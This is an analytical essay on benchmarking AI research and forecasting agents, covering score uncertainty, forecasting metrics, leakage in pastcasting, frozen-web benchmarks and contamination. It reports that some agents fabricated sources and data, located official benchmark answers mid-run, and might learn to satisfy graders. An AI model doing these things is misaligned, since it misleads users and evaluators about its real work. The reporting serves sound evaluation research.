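Claude leads on the first two measures and o1-preview leads on the last, which Mühlbacher and colleagues used for their main comparison of models. They chose the design for each task after seeing the scores. Taking the best of several results favours a model whose results vary more. If one model scores 0.25 with all four designs and another scores 1 with one design and 0 with the other three, both average 0.25, but their best scores are 0.25 and 1.

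The paper describes o1-preview as occasionally acing a task but otherwise mediocre, and Claude as consistently good. Choosing the best design for each task, instead of one design for all tasks, raised o1-preview's score by 0.116 and Claude's by only 0.027.

Mühlbacher and colleagues defend the selection as realistic if one assumes "a little bit of oversight". The resulting score is what an employer would get by running four agents and always keeping the best result. But someone would have to recognise the best result without a rubric. On the income question, that person would need to see why one curve is better than another, which means doing a good part of the analysis themselves. The best single design is a fairer measure for a claim about replacing labour, though picking it also involves some choosing after seeing the results.

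In *Mind2Web 2*, Deep Research succeeded on 28% of tasks in a single try, and on 40% at least once in three tries. If every try at every task had an independent 28% chance of success, the second figure would be 63%. The agent evidently tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks each time, which limited the benefit of repeated runs.

### How uncertain the ranking is

The paper gives each model's best score on each task, which is enough to estimate the uncertainty in o1-preview's lead of 0.021.

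| Task | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese incomes | 0.944 | 0.667 | +0.277 |
| Paying ChatGPT users | 0.122 | 0.100 | +0.022 |
| OpenAI research scientists | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| First swine flu survey | 0.153 | 0.208 | −0.055 |
| Chinese AI labs | 0.333 | 0.556 | −0.223 |
| Source of the mobile-user claim | 0.250 | 0.438 | −0.188 |
| Bitcoin forecasts | 0.583 | 0.264 | +0.319 |
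| China and Russia | 0.526 | 0.513 | +0.013 |

Since both models did the same tasks, they are best compared by the difference in their scores on each task. The eight differences have a standard deviation of 0.194, so the standard error of their mean is 0.194/√8 = 0.069, more than three times the lead. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −0.14 to +0.18, so the data are compatible with a clear advantage for either model.

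Without the income task, the order would change and Claude would lead by 0.016. If differences between tasks stayed this large, it would take roughly 350 tasks for a gap of 0.021 to be twice its standard error.

This calculation treats the eight tasks as a random sample of analysts' work, which they are not, so the interval is, if anything, too narrow. The calculation also can't separate luck in a single run from real differences between tasks. Mühlbacher and colleagues expected a fair amount of variation between runs and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any one task.

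Larger gaps are more trustworthy. GPT-4o's best designs averaged 0.307, Llama's 0.170 and GPT-4o mini's 0.096, and o1-preview beat GPT-4o mini on all eight tasks and Llama on seven. Scores were also clearly low overall. A partly right answer can earn at most 0.667, and only one of the 40 scores in the full table, o1-preview's 0.944 on Chinese incomes, is higher. A model needs a good final answer to score that high. Five successes and one partial success on six criteria, for example, would give 0.944. On the number of paying ChatGPT users, a typical market-sizing question, no model scored above 0.122.

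### How the agents failed

Mühlbacher and colleagues also read the agents' traces, or step-by-step records. The income task shows how several small errors can add up. A ReAct agent running on Claude found the official mean and median and worked out the right log-normal curve. It then confused the height of the curve with the area under it, and concluded that more than 80% of Chinese people earned over 100,000 yuan. It noted that this looked too high and tried again using the claim that the top tenth took 41% of income, but made further mistakes and arrived at less than 1%. Finally, it read about families with assets above 10 million yuan and concluded that even 1% was probably too high.

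The agent did well to doubt its first result, but it did not look for the bug. A junior analyst might make the same mistake with the curve, but she would probably ask what had gone wrong before changing her answer from 80% to 1%.

More often, agents failed to recognise a useful source. Epoch AI had published a dataset with the estimates needed for the question about Chinese AI labs. One GPT-4o agent found the file but kept searching for an article that stated the answer. In two other GPT-4o designs, a sub-agent used the dataset to answer a question about a single company, but the lead agent did not change its plan. Agents tended to favour pages whose wording matched the question over data they could have used to work out the answer.

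In many runs, the agent lost track of what it was doing. Weaker models repeated one search until they ran out of steps, often because they had not marked the first item of their plan as done. A GPT-4o agent deleted its own notes halfway through, including a promising list of companies. Agents that delegated work often gave instructions that made no sense without context, such as telling a sub-agent to fit a curve to "quintile data" without naming a country. In one case the agent left the word "exhaustive" out of its instructions, and the sub-agent returned five models when the dataset had nine.

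Answers that left out part of the question were harder to spot because their figures looked plausible. Most of the Claude and GPT-4o agents that estimated ChatGPT's paying users ignored business customers on the Enterprise plan, although OpenAI's chief operating officer had publicly put their number above 600,000.

In the most worrying failures, agents fabricated information. One o1-preview agent, asked for original sources on relations between China and Russia, returned a list of links without searching, and only one of them was real. On the income task, a GPT-4o agent that could not download a dataset made up numbers and calculated statistics from them.

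### What has changed since

Developers have since used partial credit to train agents. A model that learns only from final answers gets no signal from the useful steps in a failed run. *ABSeeker* (2026) describes a method that judges each step separately and rewards useful searches even when the final answer is wrong. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 55.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and outperformed several systems more than seven times its size on some tests. *Dr.Credit* (2026) applies the idea to written reports. Each page visit earns credit for the rubric items it helps to support, and each search earns credit for leading to useful pages. Both methods target agents' tendency to pass over a good source.

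They also make rubrics less reliable as tests. An agent trained to score well on a rubric may learn to satisfy graders instead of doing better research. *Mind2Web 2* released only ten of its tasks as a public development set, partly to keep others from using its automated judges as a training signal.

Delegation seems to have become more dependable. In 2024, adding sub-agents to a ReAct agent raised Claude's average score from 0.264 to 0.358 but left o1-preview's unchanged, and Mühlbacher and colleagues were unsure the benefit would replicate. In August 2026, *Apodex 1.1* reported that a team of agents scored zero on about half as many tasks as the same model in a ReAct loop, and that wrong assertions stayed rare. This is a developer's result on its own test, but it agrees with Claude's 2024 gain.

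Newer agents still make the old kinds of error, though. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026) sorts their failures into types. Some are mechanical, such as malformed commands, calls to tools that do not exist, and broken search queries. Others are failures of judgement, such as overlooking conflicting sources, relying too heavily on one of them, or reporting claims that none of the agent's findings support. A list of types does not show how often each occurs, and the agents studied, including one running on GPT-5, are not the strongest of late 2026.

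For an employer, the kinds of errors an agent makes matter as much as their number. An agent stuck in a loop wastes a few dollars, and its failure is obvious. An unsupported figure in a well-written report looks the same as a supported one, so a reviewer has to check every figure to find it.

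## Forecasting as a test task

Nobody knows exactly how many Chinese people have an income above 100,000 yuan, so FutureSearch had to grade the agents' methods, and its rubric contained mistakes. Forecasting questions avoid much of this problem. If someone asks in August whether a company will go public by December, the answer does not exist yet, so an agent cannot find it on a web page or recall it from training. By January the outcome is known, and the grader can check the forecast against it without deciding how a good analyst would have worked.

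Firms also pay for forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that hiring a team of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of an AI forecasting startup who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, so such stories are better evidence of the value of a good forecast than of a typical agent's skill.

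### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually give a probability, and benchmarks usually grade it with the Brier score. The grader codes each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and then calculates

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On average, a forecaster gets her best score by reporting the probability she believes.

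Suppose three of ten events happen. Ann gives all ten a 30% chance. Ben gives 60% to five events, including the three that happen, and 0% to the others. Cara gives 90% to the same five events and 0% to the others.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Cara | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.165 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ben is well calibrated because three of the five events he put at 60% happened, whereas Cara is overconfident. Refinement is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which Ann does not even attempt. If p is the share of events that happened, then

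Brier score = calibration error − refinement + p(1 − p)

Real agents also differ in calibration and refinement. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on FutureSearch's second forecasting benchmark. The agent running on xAI's Grok 4.20 had the smallest calibration error, 0.003, but the worst Brier score, 0.165, because its refinement was only 0.039. The researchers compare this agent to a meteorologist who always quotes London's average chance of rain. The agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.005 but a refinement of 0.073, which gave it a better Brier score of 0.131.

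A forecaster who always gave the overall share of events that happen as the probability would score p(1 − p), which is about 0.20 with these figures. That is a fairer baseline for judging Claude's 0.131 than the 0.25 scored by someone who always says 50%.

### The Bitcoin question

In FutureSearch's Bitcoin task, agents had to find forecasts of whether the price would pass $90,000 before 2025. Few people had forecast that exact figure, because the big platforms mostly used rounder numbers or numbers closer to the current price. A forecast for $100,000 still helps, since it gives a lower bound on the probability of passing $90,000. The web also has many poor predictions about Bitcoin. Mühlbacher and colleagues noticed that every model except GPT-4o seemed to get noticeably dumber when researching the subject, though they say this may be a fluke.

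Option prices are a better source. A call option is the right to buy something later at a fixed price, the strike. On 2 August 2024, year-end Bitcoin options cost $3,520 at a strike of $89,000 and $3,245 at $91,000. A trader who bought the first and sold the second would pay $275. If Bitcoin ended the year above $91,000, she would collect $2,000, and if it ended below $89,000 she would get nothing. Paying $275 for a chance at $2,000 makes sense if the chance is about 14%. With an adjustment for 150 days of interest at 5% a year, the calculation is

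P(ends 2024 above $90,000) ≈ e^(0.05 × 150/365) × (3,520 − 3,245) / 2,000 ≈ 0.14

But the question was whether Bitcoin would trade above $90,000 at *any* time before 2025, and it could do so in November and fall back by New Year. If the price follows a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall, then once it reaches $90,000 it is equally likely to end the year above or below that level. Only half of the paths that reach $90,000 end above it, so the chance of reaching it is about twice the 14% chance of ending the year above it, or 28%.

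Mathematicians call this argument the reflection principle. Mühlbacher and colleagues mention it in their notes but do not require agents to use it. The doubling is only approximate because real prices can drift and jump. Option prices also reflect what traders will pay to avoid risk. Still, an analyst who copied 14% from the options market would have given the client about half the right number.

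Bitcoin passed $90,000 in November 2024, so the forecast of 28% scores (1 − 0.28)² = 0.52, and the mistaken 14% scores 0.74. An enthusiast who gives every rise in Bitcoin a 95% chance scores 0.0025, the best of the three. The outcome doesn't show that 28% was too low, since events with a 28% chance happen more than a quarter of the time.

It takes many questions to show which method is better. If the true chance were 28% each time, the average score would be 0.20 for forecasts of 28%, 0.22 for forecasts of 14%, and 0.65 for the enthusiast. The gap between the first two scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 165 independent questions.

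The same caution applies to a result in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which tested agents built on eight frontier models on 287 questions. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. This does not by itself show poor forecasting, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 25% to each of a hundred events will do worse than 50% on the roughly 25 that happen.

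### Live questions and pastcasting

A live test uses questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known. This rules out cheating, but it is slow. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* puts the Good Judgment Project, the best-known human forecasting tournament, at about 500 resolved questions in four years. By the time that many questions resolve, the models that answered them are obsolete. No one can rerun a live test fairly either, because a later agent would see more recent news.

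Automation makes it easier to handle a large number of forecasting questions. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a live benchmark that automatically gathers new questions and collects the answers every day. The paper tests 25 models and agents, and its stated aim is to drive the development of agents that match professional analysts.

The alternative is pastcasting, in which agents forecast events that have already been decided, using only information from before the decision. Researchers can score the forecasts immediately and run the same questions on as many agents as they like. The danger is leakage, where the agent learns something from after the forecast date, for example through search. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) found the date filters of commercial search services unreliable, so they used an offline news archive in *FutureSim*.

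The other source is the model's training data, and telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know. It also casts doubt on several published claims that AI had beaten the best humans, most of which came from pastcasting. In one, a model scored 0.0934 against 0.0952 for a human crowd on 177 questions. The researchers had statistically recalibrated the model's forecasts but not the crowd's. Without that step, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

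Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent leakage through search in *Bench to the Future*. For each of 299 questions, FutureSearch stored a large set of web pages when it wrote the question, and agents could search only those pages. *Bench to the Future 2* has 1,417 questions from October 2025, with about 10,000 stored pages each. But a newer model may still know the answers from its training data. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of later events. Designers of pastcasting benchmarks therefore have to keep writing new questions as models are updated.

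### Checking Bench to the Future 3 for leakage

Of the third version's 2,386 questions, 2,015 have a yes-or-no answer and 371 have a numeric answer, which FutureSearch grades with an extension of the Brier score. Agents forecast as of a date in late April or May 2026. In the evaluation of June to August 2026, the best single model was Claude Opus 5 with a score of 0.120, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 0.132 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.135. The Claude models ran at a very high reasoning effort and GPT-6 Astra at a low one, so the ranking partly reflects the settings.

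Claude Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, the latest of any model tested, so the data might include some of the outcomes. FutureSearch ran five checks before publishing the model's score.

FutureSearch first looked at training cutoffs, the dates at which the models' knowledge ends. Some developers publish no cutoff, so FutureSearch asked their models about events with known dates, told them to answer "unknown" instead of guessing, and noted the last month for which they answered correctly. Of the three models tested this way, two gave dates that were months off when asked for their own cutoff, and one never answered.

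A stated cutoff does not show how much a model remembers from its last few months of data, so FutureSearch tested Claude Opus 5's recall with five multiple-choice questions about hard-to-guess events of May 2026, such as who won the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision. The model got none right and also missed the winner of April's Masters golf tournament. Its usable knowledge seems to fade around March. Five questions are very few, though, and a model that can't name a winner may still have learned roughly how events went.

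The check of timing gradients can detect such vaguer knowledge because it uses the forecasts themselves. If Claude Opus 5 owed its lead to leaked outcomes, the lead should be largest on questions that resolved soonest, since only those outcomes could be in its training data. Its lead was smaller on questions that resolved within days of late May than on those that resolved six weeks later. This check seems the most convincing of the five.

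In the confidence audit, FutureSearch looked for suspiciously confident forecasts. Claude Opus 5 made fewer forecasts with at least 98% certainty than most other models, and it never made a nearly certain, correct forecast that every other model disagreed with. The audit would detect outright knowledge of the answers, but not a shift of a few points in the forecasts toward the right answer.

FutureSearch audited the traces of Claude Opus 5's biggest wins. Every source that mattered to the argument predated the question and was available to all the models. A sample of its searches contained no terms that became relevant only later. Most of these wins were forecasts that something would not happen by a deadline. However, the traces may not show everything that influenced the forecasts.

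Together, the checks make it unlikely that leaked outcomes explain the lead of 0.012 over Claude Opus 4.8. FutureSearch acknowledges that a model with more recent training data may still have a milder advantage, because the data covers recent news better and helps the model search more precisely.

FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells forecasts, and it ranks its own system first, with a score of 0.116. That system combines several agent runs, some of them on Claude Opus 5, and FutureSearch keeps its workings private. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page republishes the results without that system. Other organisations' tests suggest the system is good but not clearly the best. By FutureSearch's account, it came second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament, and its best entry ranks 32nd of 588 on ForecastBench, a live benchmark from the Forecasting Research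 Institute.

### Agents against the best human forecasters

About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the rest from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the startup Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

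"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* notes that they and the latest models had no questions in common, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with stay fixed. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound and the institute lists the problem among its caveats. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

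Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by 9 to 20 points in four comparisons between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

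Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine a season earlier. FutureSearch lists a bot called laertes first in the final summer standings of the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted AI agents in five of the top ten places in August. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but anyone can check the leaderboard.

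The best agents are therefore about as good as the best human forecasters on this kind of question, and the typical analyst is not a superforecaster. If an analyst's job consisted of estimating the probabilities of well-defined events, these results would be strong evidence that agents could do it.

### What accuracy shows about an analyst's job

Some of that accuracy may come from market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price for each of its market questions, so an agent could do well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the entrants with that strategy. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had demonstrably beaten it after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median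 came closest.

A market's price already reflects its traders' research, and a client can read that price for free. An analyst is worth paying when there is no market, or when she has reason to think the market is wrong. A benchmark meant to test whether agents can do her job should therefore report how much they add to the best forecast already available.

Bench to the Future 2 provides better evidence of real research. Liptay and colleagues ran the models both as agents that did their own searching and as forecasters that worked from the same prepared summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 with its own research and 0.153 with the summaries (lower is better). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Claude with the summaries, scoring 0.141. Claude's lead among the agents therefore seems to have come from finding better evidence, which is much of what an analyst does.

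The choice of questions is a more serious limit. Forecasting benchmarks, like the research benchmarks, leave out questions that are hard to grade. Liptay and colleagues, for example, removed any question with ambiguous criteria. But a client is more likely to ask whether a regulator is turning against her product than whether it will publish a particular rule by 31 December. In a benchmark, someone has already turned the first question into the second, so the agent isn't tested on that step.

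Many business questions are also conditional. For example, a company may want to know what will happen to its sales if it raises its prices. If it then doesn't raise them, the forecast can't be checked, which makes conditional forecasts hard to test. Alexander lists them among the main challenges that remain for AI forecasters.

Goel and colleagues' FutureSim is somewhat closer to open-ended work. It replays the news from January to March 2026 day by day, and agents decide when to revise their forecasts on 330 questions. The questions offer no list of answers, so the agent has to come up with possible outcomes itself. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, put its highest probability on the right answer only 25% of the time. Several others scored below zero on a scale where an agent that makes no forecast gets zero.

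In 27% of the cases where GPT-5.5's final answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%. This doesn't contradict the results on yes-or-no questions, because stronger models have appeared since and naming an outcome is harder than judging one already named. It does show how much easier a yes-or-no question can make forecasting by naming a possible outcome.

An analyst also has to explain her forecast. A figure of 28% for Bitcoin is of little use to a client who doesn't know that it comes from option prices, that it covers the whole period and not just the last day, and that it assumes no drift. If the client's own guess is 80%, the analyst also has to persuade him, and a Brier score doesn't measure whether she does.

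Forecasting benchmarks can grade an agent's rationale as well as its forecast. *WorldReasoner* (2026) scores an agent's evidence and reasoning separately from the outcome. However, its reference explanations draw on what people learned after the event, so it may penalise an agent for missing a cause that nobody could have seen at the time.

Liptay and colleagues tried to limit hindsight in another way. They had expert forecasters read 130 of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts. They chose half of these because FutureSearch's more accurate system had done much better with the same stored pages. The experts judged most of the forecasts to be good work and found serious reasoning errors in 24.

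In one of those 24 cases, the question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week by the end of 2025. The agent put the probability at 72%, largely because the union's president had announced that the next phase would be total, with no going back. He had said at the same press conference that the union would meet later to decide when to begin. FutureSearch's system gave 30%, citing progress in the talks and the union's habit of giving the government more time. The union signed an agreement in December without a qualifying strike.

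The Brier score shows only that 72% was a bad forecast in this instance. The experts' reading also shows that the agent went wrong by mistaking a bargaining position for a plan. A client could use that diagnosis to decide which of the agent's other forecasts to doubt, but experienced forecasters had to produce it, and their time is part of the labour the agent is supposed to replace.

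## Running the test on a web that keeps changing

Most facts that analysts look up keep changing, whereas the answer to a forecasting question stays the same once the event is decided. For example, FutureSearch has asked agents for the highest score any agent has reported on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. A reference answer written in May is wrong in June if somebody reports a higher score in between. A question's difficulty can also change. Once a newspaper publishes a figure that used to take three sources and a calculation, an agent can find it with one search.

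Mühlbacher and colleagues also noted that Google's results vary over time, and that small differences in what an agent reads can greatly change what it does next. Two agents tested a month apart have therefore taken somewhat different tests. If the designers publish their tasks, a later agent may also find the answers online.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to stay on the live web and keep the questions and answers up to date. *Mind2Web 2* includes tasks whose answers vary over time. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *LiveResearchBench*, argue that tasks should require up-to-date information that a model can't already know. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, a test limited to facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model tested got less than 2% right. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than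 on BrowseComp, an older test of the same kind, although people found the two about equally hard. Much of the success on the older test therefore seems to have come from memory. But somebody has to keep writing and checking new questions, and each change interrupts the series of scores, as it did for Vals AI.

Another remedy is to simulate the web, as FutureSearch planned to do in 2024. Others have since built simulated settings for agents. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes ten websites with 1,800 tasks, on which the same actions always have the same result, so the only randomness left is the model's own. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) imitates a small software firm, with internal websites and co-workers whom the agent can message. In any such simulation, as with the planted traps in *TRACE*, the agent meets only the stale reports and contradictory figures that the designer thought of.

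The third remedy is a frozen web, a stored copy of real pages that every agent searches. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) gives agents a fixed collection of documents for questions derived from BrowseComp. This lets researchers separate the model's contribution from the search engine's, which is hard with a commercial search service. FutureSearch also ended up freezing the web instead of simulating it.

### Deep Research Bench

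*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) introduced FutureSearch's frozen benchmark with 89 tasks of eight types. The benchmark now has 169 tasks, each with 10,000 to 100,000 stored pages.

| Type of task | Number at launch | Example | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number | 18 | US recalls of Class II medical devices | right or wrong |
| Find a dataset | 12 | Yearly count of share offerings since 1980 | share of required datasets found |
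| Validate a claim | 12 | ChatGPT queries use at least ten times the energy of Google searches | closeness to a human's probability |
| Find the original source | 11 | Where a statistic about phishing came from | right or wrong |
| Derive a number | 10 | Months until an open model beat Google's PaLM on a knowledge test | right or wrong |
| List all cases of something | 10 | Working satellites hit in accidental collisions | share of cases found, often with a penalty for wrong ones |
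| Gather evidence | 9 | How hard the problems in a mathematics benchmark are | share of key items found |
| Compile a dataset | 7 | US software developer jobs, 2019 to 2023 | match with the reference rows |

About 40% of the original tasks came from FutureSearch's work for clients, and its staff worked out the answers. Another 25% came from research that organisations such as Epoch AI and Deloitte had already published. For these, FutureSearch blocked the agent's access to the publication and asked it to reach the same result. The researchers created the remaining 35%.

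This is a much broader sample than the eight tasks of 2024, but FutureSearch removed most of the partial credit. An agent that finds three of the four figures it needs to derive a number scores zero. Bosse and colleagues hoped that having more tasks would still make the average score rise smoothly.

The reference answers set a limit on the scores. For a claim, the score is

1 − |agent's probability − human's probability| / max(human's probability, 1 − human's probability)

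If the human analyst rated a claim 20% likely and the agent correctly rates it 0%, the agent scores 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. It would have scored 1 if it had also answered 20%. Bosse and colleagues guess that even a perfect agent would score only about 0.8 because of such judgement calls and errors in marking.

### How RetroSearch works

FutureSearch calls its frozen web RetroSearch. When staff write a task, a program searches for background on the subject, uses what it finds to generate more specific searches, and repeats the process. A second program then downloads the results. The researchers did not let an agent choose the pages, because it might collect only the pages that a similar agent would later look for.

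During the test, the agent searches as if it were using Google:

1. RetroSearch sends the agent's query to the live Google index through a commercial service.
2. It looks for a stored copy of each result in its own database and in public web archives.
3. It removes every result that has no stored copy.
4. A small language model writes a new snippet for each remaining page.
5. The agent receives the list in Google's usual format and can open the stored pages.

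The web isn't completely frozen in the first step, because today's Google still selects and ranks the results. This could give the agent hints about what has turned out to be important, though Bosse and colleagues expected the effect to be minimal. The third step may be a bigger problem in the long run. As the live web fills with newer pages, Google will return fewer pages that RetroSearch has stored, so an agent tested later will see shorter lists of results.

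### Live and frozen runs compared

Bosse and colleagues ran eleven models in a simple ReAct loop on both the live web and RetroSearch.

| Model | Live | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.385 | 0.354 |

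Nine of the eleven models did worse on the frozen web, which suggests that the crawl missed some useful pages. The ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but models with similar scores could switch order. Claude without thinking led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.03 on the live web and trailed it by 0.07 on the frozen one. Some of that change is chance, since each agent attempted each task only twice.

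The frozen web therefore seems good enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not to rank agents whose scores are a few hundredths apart. The researchers collected all these results within two months, so they tested only whether a fresh copy can stand in for the live web. A copy that is a year old may do worse.

### Do the scores rise smoothly?

At first the scores seemed to show the steady trend FutureSearch wanted. On the frozen web, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.23 and o3, from April 2025, scored 0.46. Extending a straight line through those points gives about 0.73 for June 2026, but the best score in FutureSearch's table of 10 June 2026 was 0.553, for Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone using the benchmark as an early warning system would have expected much faster progress than it later recorded. The set of tasks had grown in the meantime, but o3 scored 0.452 on the new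 set, so the two sets seem about equally hard.

The record rose in fairly small steps from o3 to Opus 4.6, but the pattern within each developer's series of models is much less regular. The effort setting in this table controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Models, from older to newer | Scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, low effort | 0.496, 0.428, 0.411, 0.351, 0.487 |
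| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8, low effort | 0.537, 0.514, 0.493 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8, high effort | 0.548, 0.553, 0.502 |

Some of these differences may be noise, and the table gives no margins of error. If the difference between two models on a single task has a standard deviation of 0.35, which is only a guess, the standard error over 169 tasks is 0.35/13 ≈ 0.027. Opus 4.8's deficit of 0.051 at high effort would then be borderline significant, and the fall of 0.145 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 would be far too large to be explained by chance.

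### Why newer models might score lower

The agent's setup is one possible explanation. Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench* notes that every model runs in the same ReAct loop with at most 50 actions. FutureSearch keeps its prompts short, on the grounds that real users do too. Bosse and colleagues found that models given such prompts often settled for the first adequate answer. FutureSearch estimates from the number of steps that GPT-5.1 took less than a third as long as GPT-5 at low effort, which is consistent with stopping early. But stopping early can't explain all the results, because GPT-5.5 took less time than GPT-5.4 and scored far higher, and Opus 4.8 took longer than Opus 4.6 at low effort and still did worse.

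The loop may also suit some models better than others. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on nine benchmarks and found that Claude models did better with one browsing program and OpenAI's models with another. In Deep Research Bench's first round, ChatGPT running o3 with its own search tool also beat FutureSearch's o3 agent, though on a small sample. To test this explanation, FutureSearch could run Opus 4.6 and 4.8 in several programs, including Anthropic's own, and explicitly ask both models to be thorough.

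Effort settings make models harder to compare because "low" may not mean the same amount of reasoning in each. FutureSearch lists GPT-5.4 only at low effort, while GPT-5.5 scores 0.053 higher at high effort than at low. But more effort doesn't reliably help. GPT-5 scored lower at high effort than at low, and Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Effort settings probably don't explain why Opus 4.8 trails Opus 4.6, since it does so at low, medium and high effort. Comparing models at equal numbers of steps or equal spending would be fairer than comparing them by effort label.

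Errors in the reference answers could penalise better agents. A newer model may give a figure published after FutureSearch wrote its answer, or judge a claim better than the human analyst did. Opus 4.6 at low effort scored 0.531 in an earlier FutureSearch analysis and 0.514 in June, while its cost per task stayed at $0.24. This would fit if somebody had corrected reference answers or marked the old runs again, although new runs could also have cost the same. A good check would be to take the tasks that Opus 4.6 got right and Opus 4.8 got wrong, hide the models' names, and have people judge both answers against the stored pages.

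RetroSearch's ageing may also be a cause. If agents tested later get shorter lists of results, newer models will look worse than they are. GPT-5.5 scored 0.540 at high effort, which suggests that the damage is limited. Bosse and colleagues also expected to rebuild the stored pages from time to time. Running Opus 4.6 again on the same day as a new model would cheaply settle whether ageing is the cause.

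Other tests provide evidence against the remaining possibility, a real plateau in research skill. On *DRACO*, a benchmark of research reports (*DRACO*, 2026), Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, Opus 4.7 scored 77.7% and Opus 4.6 scored lower still, according to a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev. Anthropic ran these tests itself, at maximum effort and with a Claude model as the judge, so the results are not neutral. But they reverse the order on Deep Research Bench, which would be surprising if Opus 4.8 were simply a worse researcher. Claude Opus 5 has also clearly beaten Opus 4.8 on FutureSearch's frozen forecasting questions.

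The most likely explanation is therefore setup and ageing tasks together, and there is little evidence of a general plateau. Newer entries would help, but by 2 December 2026 FutureSearch had added none to the table since June. Deep Research Bench has no scores for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it can't currently show how well the best agents do this kind of work.

### Answers found during a run

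CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real situation. Unlike leakage through training data, this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

Kapoor and colleagues found such cases by reading what their agents did instead of just looking at the scores. The agents completed 21,730 runs. For 1,634 of these, from three benchmarks, a language model read the step-by-step logs and flagged suspicious behaviour, such as a search for the benchmark's own name. The researchers then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. On AssistantBench, a set of web research errands, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer, either in the published dataset or in a paper. Judged by score alone, these would have counted as successful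 research. The logs also showed that another benchmark's builders had mistakenly put real test questions among the examples given to their agent.

Eight cases hardly affect an average, but the problem can be much larger where questions circulate widely. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of medical questions, many of them copied on exam-preparation sites. They distinguished between pages that only pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question, and pages that also gave the answer. On the worst-affected set, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The effect on scores was at most 4%, partly because agents can answer many such questions without searching. On one set, the agent scored 89% with its search tool switched off.

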